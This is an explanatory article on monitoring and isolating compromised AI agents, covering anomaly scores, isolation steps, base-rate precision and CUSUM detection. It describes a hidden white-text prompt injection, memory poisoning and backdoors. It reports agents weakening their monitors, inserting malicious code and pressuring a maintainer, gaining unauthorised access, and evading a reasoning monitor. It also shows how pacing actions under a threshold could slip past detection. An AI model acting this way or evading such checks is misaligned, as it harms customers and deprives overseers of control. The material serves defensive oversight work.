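# Detecting and isolating compromised AI model instances: design, false alarms and testing

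## Compromised model instances, detection and isolation

A model instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context (the text it is working from), memory, tools and credentials. An instance that takes actions through tools over many steps is an agent. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write code and search company data. They often run too many for staff to watch, so they leave much of the watching to a monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that scores each instance's behaviour. An instance is compromised if it acts outside what its operator allowed, whether an attacker caused this or the model did so uninstructed. Isolation means cutting a compromised instance off from some or all of what it needs to do harm.

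In a hypothetical case, a retailer's customer-service agent is handling a warranty claim. The customer has attached a document with a hidden instruction, written in white text on a white page, to look up other customers' accounts and copy their addresses into the reply. The agent reads the document at the fifth step of its task. It opens an unrelated customer's record at the seventh step and two more at the eighth and ninth.

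### From the log to the restart

The first step is logging. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), a guide from an industry consortium, recommends recording the time of each action, the identity behind it, the model's input and output text, the documents it retrieved, the tools it called, and a session number that links these records. In order, the records form the trajectory, which is the full account of what the agent read, wrote and did. The trajectory should include raw outputs because a model will generally not produce the same text twice from the same input, so an investigator cannot rely on rerunning the task to recover them.

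Who writes the log also matters. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past. It recommends relying on the log of the system the agent acts on, here the customer database, and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim.

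The monitor compares the log with a baseline, a description of normal behaviour. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), suggests tracking outbound email and retrievals across customers for a customer-support agent, and commit rates and commands executed for a coding agent. Using one generic threshold for both agents would cause false alarms or missed detections.

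Suppose that the retailer's agent normally opens 1.2 customer records per conversation, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A simple anomaly score is the distance from that average in standard deviations:

score = (records opened − 1.2) / 0.5

The claimant's own record and one stranger's give a score of 1.6. A second stranger's record raises it to 3.6, and a third raises it to 5.6. With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off at step nine. With a threshold of 3, it would go off at step eight and spare one customer, but a family calling about three accounts at once would also set it off.

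Someone then has to decide whether the alarm is genuine. The Coalition for Secure AI puts this decision at the start of triage, together with an estimate of which users and data the incident affects. AWS lists manual quarantine as a common mistake, because the agent may keep running for hours before a human intervenes. A system can follow both sources by isolating the agent first and having a person review the alarm afterwards, though a healthy agent then sits idle until the review.

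AWS describes a sequence in which software first copies the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then attaches a policy to the agent's account that denies every request, and finally notifies dependent workflows so that they can switch to a fallback. This order preserves evidence for the investigation, but it leaves the agent live during the copying. AWS aims to finish isolation within minutes of detection, and an agent that opens a record every few seconds could open dozens in that time. Where the platform allows it, pausing the instance before copying it would stop the agent from acting in the meantime.

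Restoration should be slower, and AWS wants more than one person to authorise it. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, three US agencies went further in their October 2026 guidance, advising operators to rebuild from verified copies of the model and its software, check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying its trajectory.

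### Routes to compromise

The white-on-white instruction is a prompt injection, which means it is hidden in material an agent reads and the agent then follows it. This kind of injection affects only one context, unless the agent saves something for later.

Many agents save information between sessions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a document from a routine web search that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. One attack in the survey, MINJA, uses only ordinary queries to plant false entries in memory and has an injection success rate of 98.2%. That rate doesn't measure how often the planted entries lead to harmful actions.

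An attacker with stolen credentials does not need to touch the model. Anyone who holds the agent's key to the customer database can query it, and the database log will attribute the queries to the agent. Attackers can also exploit keys used in building the software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists a case in which a destructive instruction entered an official release of the Amazon Q extension through a compromised build credential. Defenders may not know which keys exist. AWS (2026) notes, in slides on preparing for AI incidents, that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that never appear in the inventories responders work from.

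A backdoor is behaviour that is planted in a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and appears only when a trigger is present. BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that Chu reviews, covers eight backdoor strategies. Every instance running the same weights has the same backdoor, so isolating one instance doesn't remove it from the others.

An agent can also depart from its task without an attacker's involvement. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some of the providers' safeguards,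 so the result does not measure how often products on sale would fail. The runs do show that agents can cross a boundary without an outsider directing them. The US agencies' term "control incident" covers only such cases.

Ordinary mistakes make detection harder still. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines an anomaly as anything before, during or after a task that interrupts it or prevents its effective completion. This includes invented facts and bad plans as well as attacks. A support agent that misreads an account number and tries the neighbouring ones leaves much the same database entries as the agent with the poisoned attachment.

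### The same behaviour, a different repair

In each of these cases, a monitor of the agent's actions may have the same evidence, which is four customers' records in one conversation. Sometimes the log also contains the document that caused the behaviour, which makes the cause clear. The cause is harder to identify when it is a memory entry planted weeks ago or a trigger that nobody recognises.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that defenders who do not fully understand the trigger can still stop a spreading compromise by revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, rebuilding stored state and restoring from protected backups.

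Repair depends on the cause. The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbook for prompt injection sets the response by the source of the injected text. If the text came from a user, the response is to suspend the session and call in a human, and if it came from a retrieved document, to filter the document or remove content from it. If it came from the agent's own configuration, the agent is taken offline. Poisoned memory entries must be deleted or relabeled, leaked keys must be replaced, and a tampered model must be rolled back to an earlier, secure version.

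None of this would help with an uninstructed departure, because the documents are clean and the keys are safe. A fresh copy with the same task and permissions may well do the same thing again, so the operator has to change the task, the permissions or the model's training. Training can make the problem worse, and under the US guidance, as summarised by the National Law Review, recovery from an incident during training should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time.

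Blocking an output does not repair the agent that produced it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through their own experience, treats blocking one output as a runtime response only. Anyone who claims more has to identify the memory, summary, workflow rule or skill that caused the output and show that they have repaired it. If the retailer only blocked the reply containing the addresses, the instruction could still be in the agent's memory when it serves the next customer.

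### Unusual, forbidden, or known to be hostile

The score in the retailer's case is a form of anomaly detection, which flags unusual activity without needing a description of an attack. A rule check needs no statistics. The rule "This agent may open only the record of the customer in the conversation" would have stopped the agent at step seven, before it read any stranger's address. A classifier trained on known attacks could have flagged the hidden sentence in the attachment at step five.

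Rules can't cover everything, because someone has to foresee each case. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that policy engines, the software that enforces such rules, depend heavily on a precise definition of how tools interact. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, gives an example of a suspicious request that an access rule can miss. An agent called SalesGenie has permission to read sales reports and tries to query a highly sensitive strategy document. The access rule lets the request through because the agent and the employee who prompted it both hold valid certificates and have access to sales reports. A second check looks at context and flags the request as suspicious, because the employee works only on financial-services accounts in one region, while the document holds company-level data for financial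 reporting. This is an illustrative scenario, so it doesn't show how often the second check would be right.

Detectors that rely on knowledge of past attacks can miss new ones. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a monitoring system for agents on shared supercomputers. It includes a simple relative of the trained classifier, a database of known injection patterns such as hidden instructions and base64-encoded commands. The database is off by default, and the rest of the system works without it. It catches only the patterns it contains. A trained classifier may also catch rewordings and close variants, but it may still miss a new kind of attack.

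Anomaly detection can notice a new kind of compromise if it looks unusual. But it can also flag harmless activity. If a retailer recalls a faulty kettle and tells its agent to warn every buyer, the agent may open four thousand customer records before lunch, which it has never done before. On another day, the agent may open one record and send one reply of ordinary length. Those counts are normal, but the reply directs a payment to a fraudster's bank account. Chu argues more generally that agents can cause harm through a combination of actions, each of which the operator had authorised.

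### Degrees of isolation

Isolation ranges from a question to a general shutdown. Even the severe measures leave something behind.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Selected actions, until a person agrees | Reading, planning and every action not on the list |
| Withdraw one tool | All use of that tool | Other tools, some of which may reach the same data |
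| Revoke credentials | Access to systems that check them | The process, with everything it has already read |
| Cut the network | Traffic to other machines | Local code and files, and the model if it runs locally |
| Stop model output | New decisions by this instance | Scripts it has started, scheduled jobs, saved memory |
| Shut down every similar instance | New decisions by all the copies | Poisoned documents and memory, changes made elsewhere |

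The mildest steps are easy to undo. *Beyond Zero* separates challenges, which the user clears by passing a check, from containments, which revoke some or all access and may stay in force until the security team has interviewed the user and a manager. AEGIS has four levels. It throttles the agent's processor and memory, then withdraws access to shared storage, then suspends the job, and finally terminates it and revokes its credentials. Throttling suits an agent that does harm through many actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* notes that rate limits reduce the impact of a compromised agent but cannot prevent a single high-impact action. The same paper rates sandboxes, closed environments with limited system access, as strong containment even when the agent's reasoning is already compromised, especially for agents that execute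 code.

Isolating a compromised agent requires both stopping its process and revoking its credentials. AWS warns that if the credentials stay valid after the process is stopped, anyone can restart the agent with the same identity and permissions. Revoking only the credentials leaves a running process that still holds the data in its context, such as strangers' addresses. Delegation makes isolation harder because a sub-agent may have credentials of its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for contractual controls on agents, recommends that revoking a credential also invalidate every credential derived from it. Where full termination would cause significant loss, it recommends narrowing the agent's scope instead.

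Shutting down every similar instance makes sense when they may share the cause of the compromise, such as weights, a memory store or a poisoned document. The US guidance, as described by the National Law Review, recommends a milder response, which is to shut down the affected trajectories automatically and pause similar agents while investigators check them for involvement. An organisation can only do that if it knows which agents are similar and what each has accessed or changed. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that failing to understand the scope of an incident could lead to excessive system-wide suspension. In the retailer's case, that would mean suspending all customer service because of one attachment.

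### Counting hits and errors

A few counts measure how good a monitor is. Suppose the retailer tests its monitor on 1,000 runs and plants attacks in 50 of them, and all 50 attacks take effect.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised runs | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Healthy runs | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of compromised runs that the monitor flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy runs that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are compromised, here 45 of 64, or about 70%. If the other two rates stay fixed, precision falls with the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are compromised (here 5%).

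In daily operation the retailer would know only the bottom row. It could calculate the precision by reviewing the 64 alarms, but not the true-positive rate, because it would not know which of the 936 runs without an alarm were the five missed ones. The true-positive rate therefore nearly always comes from tests with planted attacks, and it holds only for attacks like those.

Detection delay is the time or number of steps between compromise and alarm. In the warranty case, the agent read the document at step five and the alarm went off at step nine, a delay of four steps involving three strangers' records. The time between checks can limit how short the delay gets. AEGIS, which checked once a second, detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about half a second. That is half the interval between checks, about what we would expect if most of the delay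 was spent waiting for the next check. Twelve successful trials are little evidence of how it would perform against harder attacks. An average delay also covers only the runs that the monitor caught, so it leaves out the five missed runs in the table. A monitor that catches only quick and obvious attacks can therefore have a very short average delay.

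## What probability theory says about alarms and isolation

In the retailer's test, the testers planted attacks that compromised one run in twenty. The share of compromised runs is probably far smaller in daily operation. Most of the monitor's alarms would then be false, even if its true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same.

### Precision when compromise is rare

Write b for the base rate, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate. Of all runs, a share b × t is compromised and sets off the alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f is healthy and sets it off anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both, which is Bayes' rule:

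precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

If 5% of the retailer's runs are compromised, and the detector flags 90% of those and 2% of the rest, the formula gives the 70% precision in the table. If only one run in 10,000 is compromised and the detector's rates stay the same, precision falls to less than half a percent.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of compromise by t / f, the likelihood ratio. The retailer's monitor has a ratio of 45, so an alarm turns odds of 1 to 19 into 45 to 19, which is again a probability of 70%. It turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into only 45 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.45%.

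Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that watches computer networks for intruders. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of about 66%. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, precision would still be about 58%. But with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector caught every intrusion.

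Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He also doubted that people would keep responding to alarms, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. In published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and called for measurements to replace it.

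At least one count is now available for AI agents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six were against the same organisation.

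Suppose that a monitor with a true-positive rate of 95% had watched all these runs. It would have flagged 5.7 of the six on average. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 5.7 | 14 | 29% |
| 0.001% | 5.7 | 1.4 | 80% |

Even with a perfect true-positive rate, precision in the second row would rise only from 3.9% to 4.1%. For half the alarms to be genuine, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one in 25,000 healthy runs.

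The base rate is uncertain because six is a small count. Even if the six runs were independent, that count would be compatible with a long-run average of about two to thirteen. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that range puts precision between roughly 1.5% and 8%. Four runs against one target are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Undetected incidents would raise the base rate, and precision with it. If the 141,006 runs had contained twelve compromised runs instead of six, precision in the second row would be about 7.5%. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts with internet access that its first search had missed. The base rate may also be very different for a customer-service agent, because these runs were hacking exercises, without the safeguards that ship with the released models, in an environment that someone had connected to the internet by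 mistake.

Estimating the workload from a false-positive rate also requires knowing what the monitor counts as one case. Axelsson counted blocks of ten log records and named the choice of unit as an open problem. For agents, the unit can be a step or a whole run. If the 0.1% applies to each step and a healthy run has 200 steps, about 18% of healthy runs will set off at least one alarm, assuming that the errors are independent. Over 141,000 runs, this would be more than 25,000 false alarms.

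### When isolation is worth its cost

Low precision doesn't by itself mean that an operator should ignore alarms. Let c be the cost of isolating a healthy instance, L the loss from leaving a compromised one running, and p the probability that the instance is compromised, given everything the monitor has seen. Isolating costs (1 − p) × c on average, because the cost arises only if the instance is healthy. Leaving it running costs p × L on average. Isolation is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × c, and rearranging gives the rule:

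isolate when p > c / (c + L)

The threshold for isolating an instance is a 50% probability of compromise if a miss does as much harm as a false isolation, and 1% if a miss does 99 times as much.

When an alarm is the only information available, p equals the precision. In the example with 141 false alarms and 5.7 true ones, isolating on every alarm is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 25 times as much harm as a false isolation (141 / 5.7). With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, that threshold falls to about 2.5 times. A bank whose agent can move money might accept the monitor with more false alarms, but a company whose agent drafts newsletters probably shouldn't.

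This rule is too generous to isolation, because it assumes that isolation averts the whole loss. By the time the alarm goes off, some of the harm has already happened. L should therefore be replaced by A, the part of the loss that isolation can still avert:

isolate when p > c / (c + A)

Suppose a compromised agent copies 100 customer records, one per step, and each lost record costs the company as much as one false isolation. Isolating the agent at the start saves all 100 records. After 75 steps, isolation saves only 25, which is the break-even point for an alarm with a precision of 4%. From then on, isolating on such an alarm costs more on average than it saves, even though the agent is still copying records.

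Some harm grows faster the longer it continues. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), a review of methods for spotting changes in many data streams, describes a cost of delay that grows exponentially, for cases in which one event triggers others. If each step of delay costs 10% more than the one before, a delay of 20 steps costs about 3.6 times as much as a delay of ten. The harm from a compromise that spreads from agent to agent might grow this way.

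The rule also applies to milder measures than full isolation, which differ in cost and in how much loss they avert. In a made-up case, full isolation costs $500 if the instance is healthy and averts a loss of $5,000 if it is compromised. Asking a person to approve each sensitive action costs $20 and averts $2,000. Approval is worth its cost once p, the probability of compromise, passes about 1%. Full isolation is better than doing nothing above about 9%, but better than approval only above about 14%. For an alarm with a precision of 4%, the best response is to ask for approval and keep monitoring the instance.

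Security researchers faced the same dilemma before AI agents existed. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting. Waiting helps if the instance's next few steps provide more evidence, which sequential detection uses.

### Adding up evidence step by step

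A series of odd steps can be strong evidence even when each one alone proves little. Walter Shewhart developed the oldest control charts for factories in the 1920s. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that these charts compare each measurement with fixed limits and ignore the earlier ones, so they can be very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed accumulating the evidence instead, using a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

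CUSUM needs two descriptions of behaviour, one for a healthy instance and one for a compromised instance. At each step the monitor asks how probable its observation is under each description, and takes the logarithm of the ratio:

evidence = log (probability if compromised / probability if healthy)

It adds this number to a running sum W. If the sum would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero. The alarm goes off when W exceeds a height h:

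new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + evidence)

Suppose the retailer's monitor records whether each step reads anything outside the current customer's file. A healthy agent does so in 10% of steps, for example to look up the returns policy, and a compromised agent does so in 50%. Each step with an outside read adds log(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.61 to W, and each step without one adds log(0.5 / 0.9) = −0.59. When a healthy agent checks the returns policy once, W rises from zero to 1.61 and is back at zero three ordinary steps later. A compromised agent usually makes another outside read before W returns to zero, so W tends to keep rising.

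On average, a healthy step lowers the sum by 0.37 and a compromised step raises it by 0.51. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, the average evidence per step is negative before the change and positive after it, as long as the two descriptions are correct and differ. The average after the change is the information gained per step, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure in nats when they use natural logarithms.

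The reset at zero lets the monitor react to a change in the middle of a long task. Without it, an agent's sum would be about −370 after 1,000 healthy steps. If the agent were then compromised, the sum would take more than 700 steps just to climb back to zero.

#### The price of fewer false alarms

The height h sets the rate of false alarms. Halme and Koivunen give the standard guarantee that a healthy instance runs for at least e^h steps on average before a false alarm. This holds because a healthy instance's likelihood ratio has an average of 1, however many steps go into it. The ratio is also never negative, so from any given starting point, the probability that it ever reaches e^h is at most 1 in e^h. Each step adds one new starting point.

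After a compromise, W has to climb to h and gains a fixed amount per step on average, so

delay ≈ h / information gained per step

With h = 11.5 and 0.5 nats per step, a healthy instance runs for about 100,000 steps between false alarms, and the detection delay is about 23 steps. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer raises h by 2.3 and adds fewer than five steps to the delay.

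If each of the 141,006 evaluation runs had 100 steps, one false alarm per 100,000 steps would be one per 1,000 healthy runs. That is the 0.1% false-positive rate from the worked example, and precision is again about 4%. Raising h to 13.8 would increase precision to about 29% if the monitor still caught 95% of compromised runs before they ended, but the delay would rise from 23 steps to 28. An operator can judge those five extra steps by how much loss isolation could prevent during them.

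In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are rare. He judged procedures by their worst case because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on him, notes, no procedure has the shortest delay for every possible moment of change. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, these early results assumed that the observations are independent and that both descriptions of behaviour are known.

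Even an optimal detection rule can be slow. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average of a noisy measurement shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which provides only 0.005 nats of information per step. With h at 11.5, the expected delay would be about 2,300 steps, and most agent tasks would be over by then. If a compromised agent behaves almost like a healthy one, no choice of h will produce both a short delay and few false alarms, so the remedy is to observe something more informative.

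#### From one instance to a fleet

A company with 1,000 agents runs 1,000 sums at once, and any of them can give a false alarm. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025) calculates this effect for independent sums on the links of a network. With N sums, the guaranteed average time to the first false alarm falls from e^h to e^h / (N + 1). For 1,000 agents and h = 11.5, that is about 100 steps instead of 100,000. Raising h by 6.9 would restore the original average time but delay detection by about 14 more steps.

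Even that guarantee covers only the average time to the first false alarm. *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* points out that a long average doesn't control how many false alarms occur at any particular moment. An operator could go months without one and then get more in a single morning than the staff can review.

Another approach connects CUSUM's step-by-step evidence with the isolation rule. In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev assumed a known chance of change at each step and updated p, the probability that the change had already happened, after each observation. Halme and Koivunen describe his result that the best way to minimize a combination of the false-alarm probability and the average delay is to raise the alarm as soon as p reaches a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 90%, at most 10% of alarms are false. They add that using the same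 threshold for every data stream also limits the expected share of false alarms across all of them, however many there are. A fleet operator who isolated instances only when p was at least 50% could therefore expect at least half of the isolations to be justified.

The sequential threshold shouldn't be lower than c / (c + A), because that formula only compares isolating now with never isolating. A monitor that keeps watching can also wait one step and isolate then if the evidence has grown. Waiting is attractive when the next step will be informative and can do little harm. There is little reason to wait if the next step could be an irreversible payment.

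Shiryaev's approach needs a starting base rate of compromise, which is uncertain because some incidents go undetected. An operator can set CUSUM's alarm threshold, h, without a base rate, but needs one to predict precision, the share of alarms that are real.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to detect when a model starts to invent facts within a text. It calculates a theoretical minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens (words or parts of words) at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A CUSUM-like detector with evidence scores learned from data took 11 to 13 tokens, against 31 for a simpler detector that judged each token separately. Accumulating evidence shortened the delay, but it was still about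 nine times the theoretical minimum, and it was measured only on the cases that the detector caught.

### What a second check adds

An operator can also gather more evidence by sending each alarm to a second monitor or a person. In the worked example, 5.7 of the 147 alarms are true. If the second check confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones, about 5.1 true alarms and seven false alarms remain, so precision rises from 4% to 42%. However, the second check also dismisses about half a compromised run that the first monitor caught.

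The first alarm multiplied the odds of compromise by 950 and the second by 18. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the checks make their mistakes independently. The 5% must be the second check's error rate on healthy runs that the first monitor has already flagged. These are the strangest healthy runs, so a check that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary runs may well flag a much larger share of these.

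Suppose some of the first monitor's false alarms always fool the second check too, and the 5% applies only to the rest. The last column shows how much isolating on the alarms left after the second check would reduce harm, measured in false isolations, if a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false isolation.

| False alarms that always fool both | False alarms left | Precision | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
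| None | 7 | 42% | 121 |
| 20% | 34 | 13% | 94 |
| 50% | 74 | 6.5% | 54 |
| All | 141 | 3.5% | −13 |

With the first monitor alone, the saving would be close to zero. A second check that shares half of the first monitor's mistakes is therefore still useful, although precision barely changes. If it shares all of them, its only effect is to lose true alarms. The table leaves out the cost of the reviews and the harm done during them.

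Monitors can also make the same mistake on a compromised run. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A second monitor that reads the same reasoning might not help. Checking the network traffic would at least use evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of what it was doing.

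Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, return to Axelsson's argument and recommend analysing false positives as closely as true positives. This is useful for a staged system because the second check has to recognise the first monitor's false alarms.

Anthropic's wider search used two stages. A first scan checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. The first scan raised the base rate about fiftyfold, from roughly one in 69 million to one in 1.3 million. Even at that rate, the second stage could wrongly flag only about seven of the 9.2 million transcripts if half of its alarms were to be genuine. It also could not catch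 a compromised run that had left no sign the first scan could recognise, because that run would never have reached it.

### Assumptions behind the calculations

The isolation rule assumes that the operator knows how harmful a miss and a false isolation are. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, but a rough estimate of it may not settle the decision. If a miss is between 10 and 100 times as harmful as a false isolation, the threshold is between 9% and 1%, so an alarm with a precision of 4% may or may not justify isolation.

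CUSUM assumes that healthy behaviour is stable. Suppose that during a recall like the kettle's, healthy agents read outside the customer's file in 30% of steps instead of 10%. The sum then rises by 0.07 per step on average, and a healthy agent working on the recall will set off the alarm after about 160 steps. *Quickest Change Detection with Confusing Change* (2024) studies this problem and sets a separate requirement for the time to a false alarm after a harmless change. An operator can apply this requirement only to harmless changes that somebody has anticipated.

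An agent's steps are not independent either. Eight outside reads in a row are enough to push the sum from zero past 11.5. If each step independently had a 10% chance of being an outside read, any given eight steps would all be outside reads about once in 100 million times. An agent that reads a long returns manual page by page routinely makes eight in a row. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitors should treat a model's interactions as a dependent process, in which earlier answers, tools and users influence what comes next. She suggests looking for changes in the model's behaviour given its history, and lists recalibration, human review and suspension of a single feature among the possible responses to an alarm.

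Statisticians have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm whose false-alarm guarantee holds without independence, provided the reference rate is at least as high as the rate without an attack. *E-detectors* (2022) bounds the average time to a false alarm without a known likelihood ratio, and *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) deals with scores for which only the mean is specified. These methods mainly preserve guarantees about false alarms. How quickly they catch a compromise still depends on how the compromised agent behaves.

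A wrong description of compromise can be worse than a wrong description of health, because nothing draws attention to the error. The retailer's monitor is built on the assumption that a compromised agent reads outside the file in half of its steps. If the true share is below about 27%, the sum falls on average even after the compromise, and the alarm goes off only by chance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work showing that with a wrong model, the detection delay can exceed the time between false alarms. A compromised agent can then be expected to take at least as long to set off an alarm as a healthy one.

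The calculations also assume that the attacker doesn't react. Axelsson expected skilled intruders to vary their techniques, and he warned that they could gradually train an anomaly detector to classify their activity as normal. An attacker who knew the 27% limit in the retailer's monitor could have the agent open a stranger's record at every fourth step and do nothing unusual in between.

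## Experiments that detect compromise from an agent's actions

The retailer's monitor tracks only one number, and somebody had to guess its value for healthy and compromised runs. Several research groups have built monitors with richer baselines, using tool calls and logs that an operator can collect without access to the model's weights. An attacker who keeps one number below its limit might still change a broader pattern, such as the order in which the agent uses its tools.

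### Learning the usual order of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that learns this order from healthy runs. (It is a different system from AEGIS, the monitor for supercomputers.) TraceAegis uses the traffic through a gateway between the agent and its tools: which tools the agent called, what it sent, what came back, and in which order. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may be unable to see.

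To build the baseline, the software sorts the tools into levels. One test agent, which directs patients to clinic departments, fetches a list of valid symptoms, uses another tool to find which departments suit the patient, and then gets a checklist from each department. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent may get either the orthopaedic or the psychiatric checklist first. Both orders occur in healthy runs, so the software puts the two department tools on the same level and splits the run into two units that each end in one department. Without the split, every combination of departments would look like a separate pattern.

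A language model then writes a rule for each unit. For example, it writes one rule from a run in which knee pain leads to orthopaedics and another from a run in which arm pain does, then merges them into a rule that accepts either symptom.

The software first tests whether a new run's units fit the levels and sequences from the healthy runs, and flags the run if they don't. If they do, the language model compares the conditions in the run with those in the rule. It accepts approximate matches, so "chest discomfort" counts as "chest pain". The output is either "normal" or "abnormal", and an abnormal result includes which check failed. There is no graded score, so operators can't move a threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms, as they can with CUSUM.

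Liu and colleagues tested the design on the clinic agent, which could choose among 18 departments, and on an agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs. Half of the abnormal runs broke the usual sequence because the user asked for something outside the agent's job, such as a search for sensitive files, or because a tool returned malicious instructions. The other half kept a familiar sequence but broke its logic, such as when the clinic agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

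For comparison, five language models judged the same runs without the levels and rules. The results include precision and true-positive rates but no false-positive rates. The published figures fit a test on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs per agent, which would give these counts for the two best models:

| Agent | Detector | Abnormal runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 233 | 15 |
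| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 289 | 10 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 233 | 6 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 291 | 23 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 227 | 12 |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 with TraceAegis | 280 | 21 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B alone | 147 | 7 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B with TraceAegis | 280 | 18 |

TraceAegis had a true-positive rate of 93% to 97% and a false-positive rate of about 3% to 8%. It caught many more anomalies than the models did alone, but in three of the four comparisons it also raised more false alarms. A clinic with 1,000 normal runs a day would get 33 to 77 false alarms. But with Gemma-3-27B, the smallest of the five models, TraceAegis would have flagged about 36% of the clinic's normal runs.

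Most of the benefit came from the levels. When the researchers removed them, the DeepSeek version flagged nearly half of the clinic's normal runs. In one example, the rules had merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single pattern. The sequence check was the more dependable of the two checks. In the purchasing test, TraceAegis caught all 150 broken sequences whichever language model it used, and between 64 and 130 of the 150 anomalies with a familiar sequence, depending on the model.

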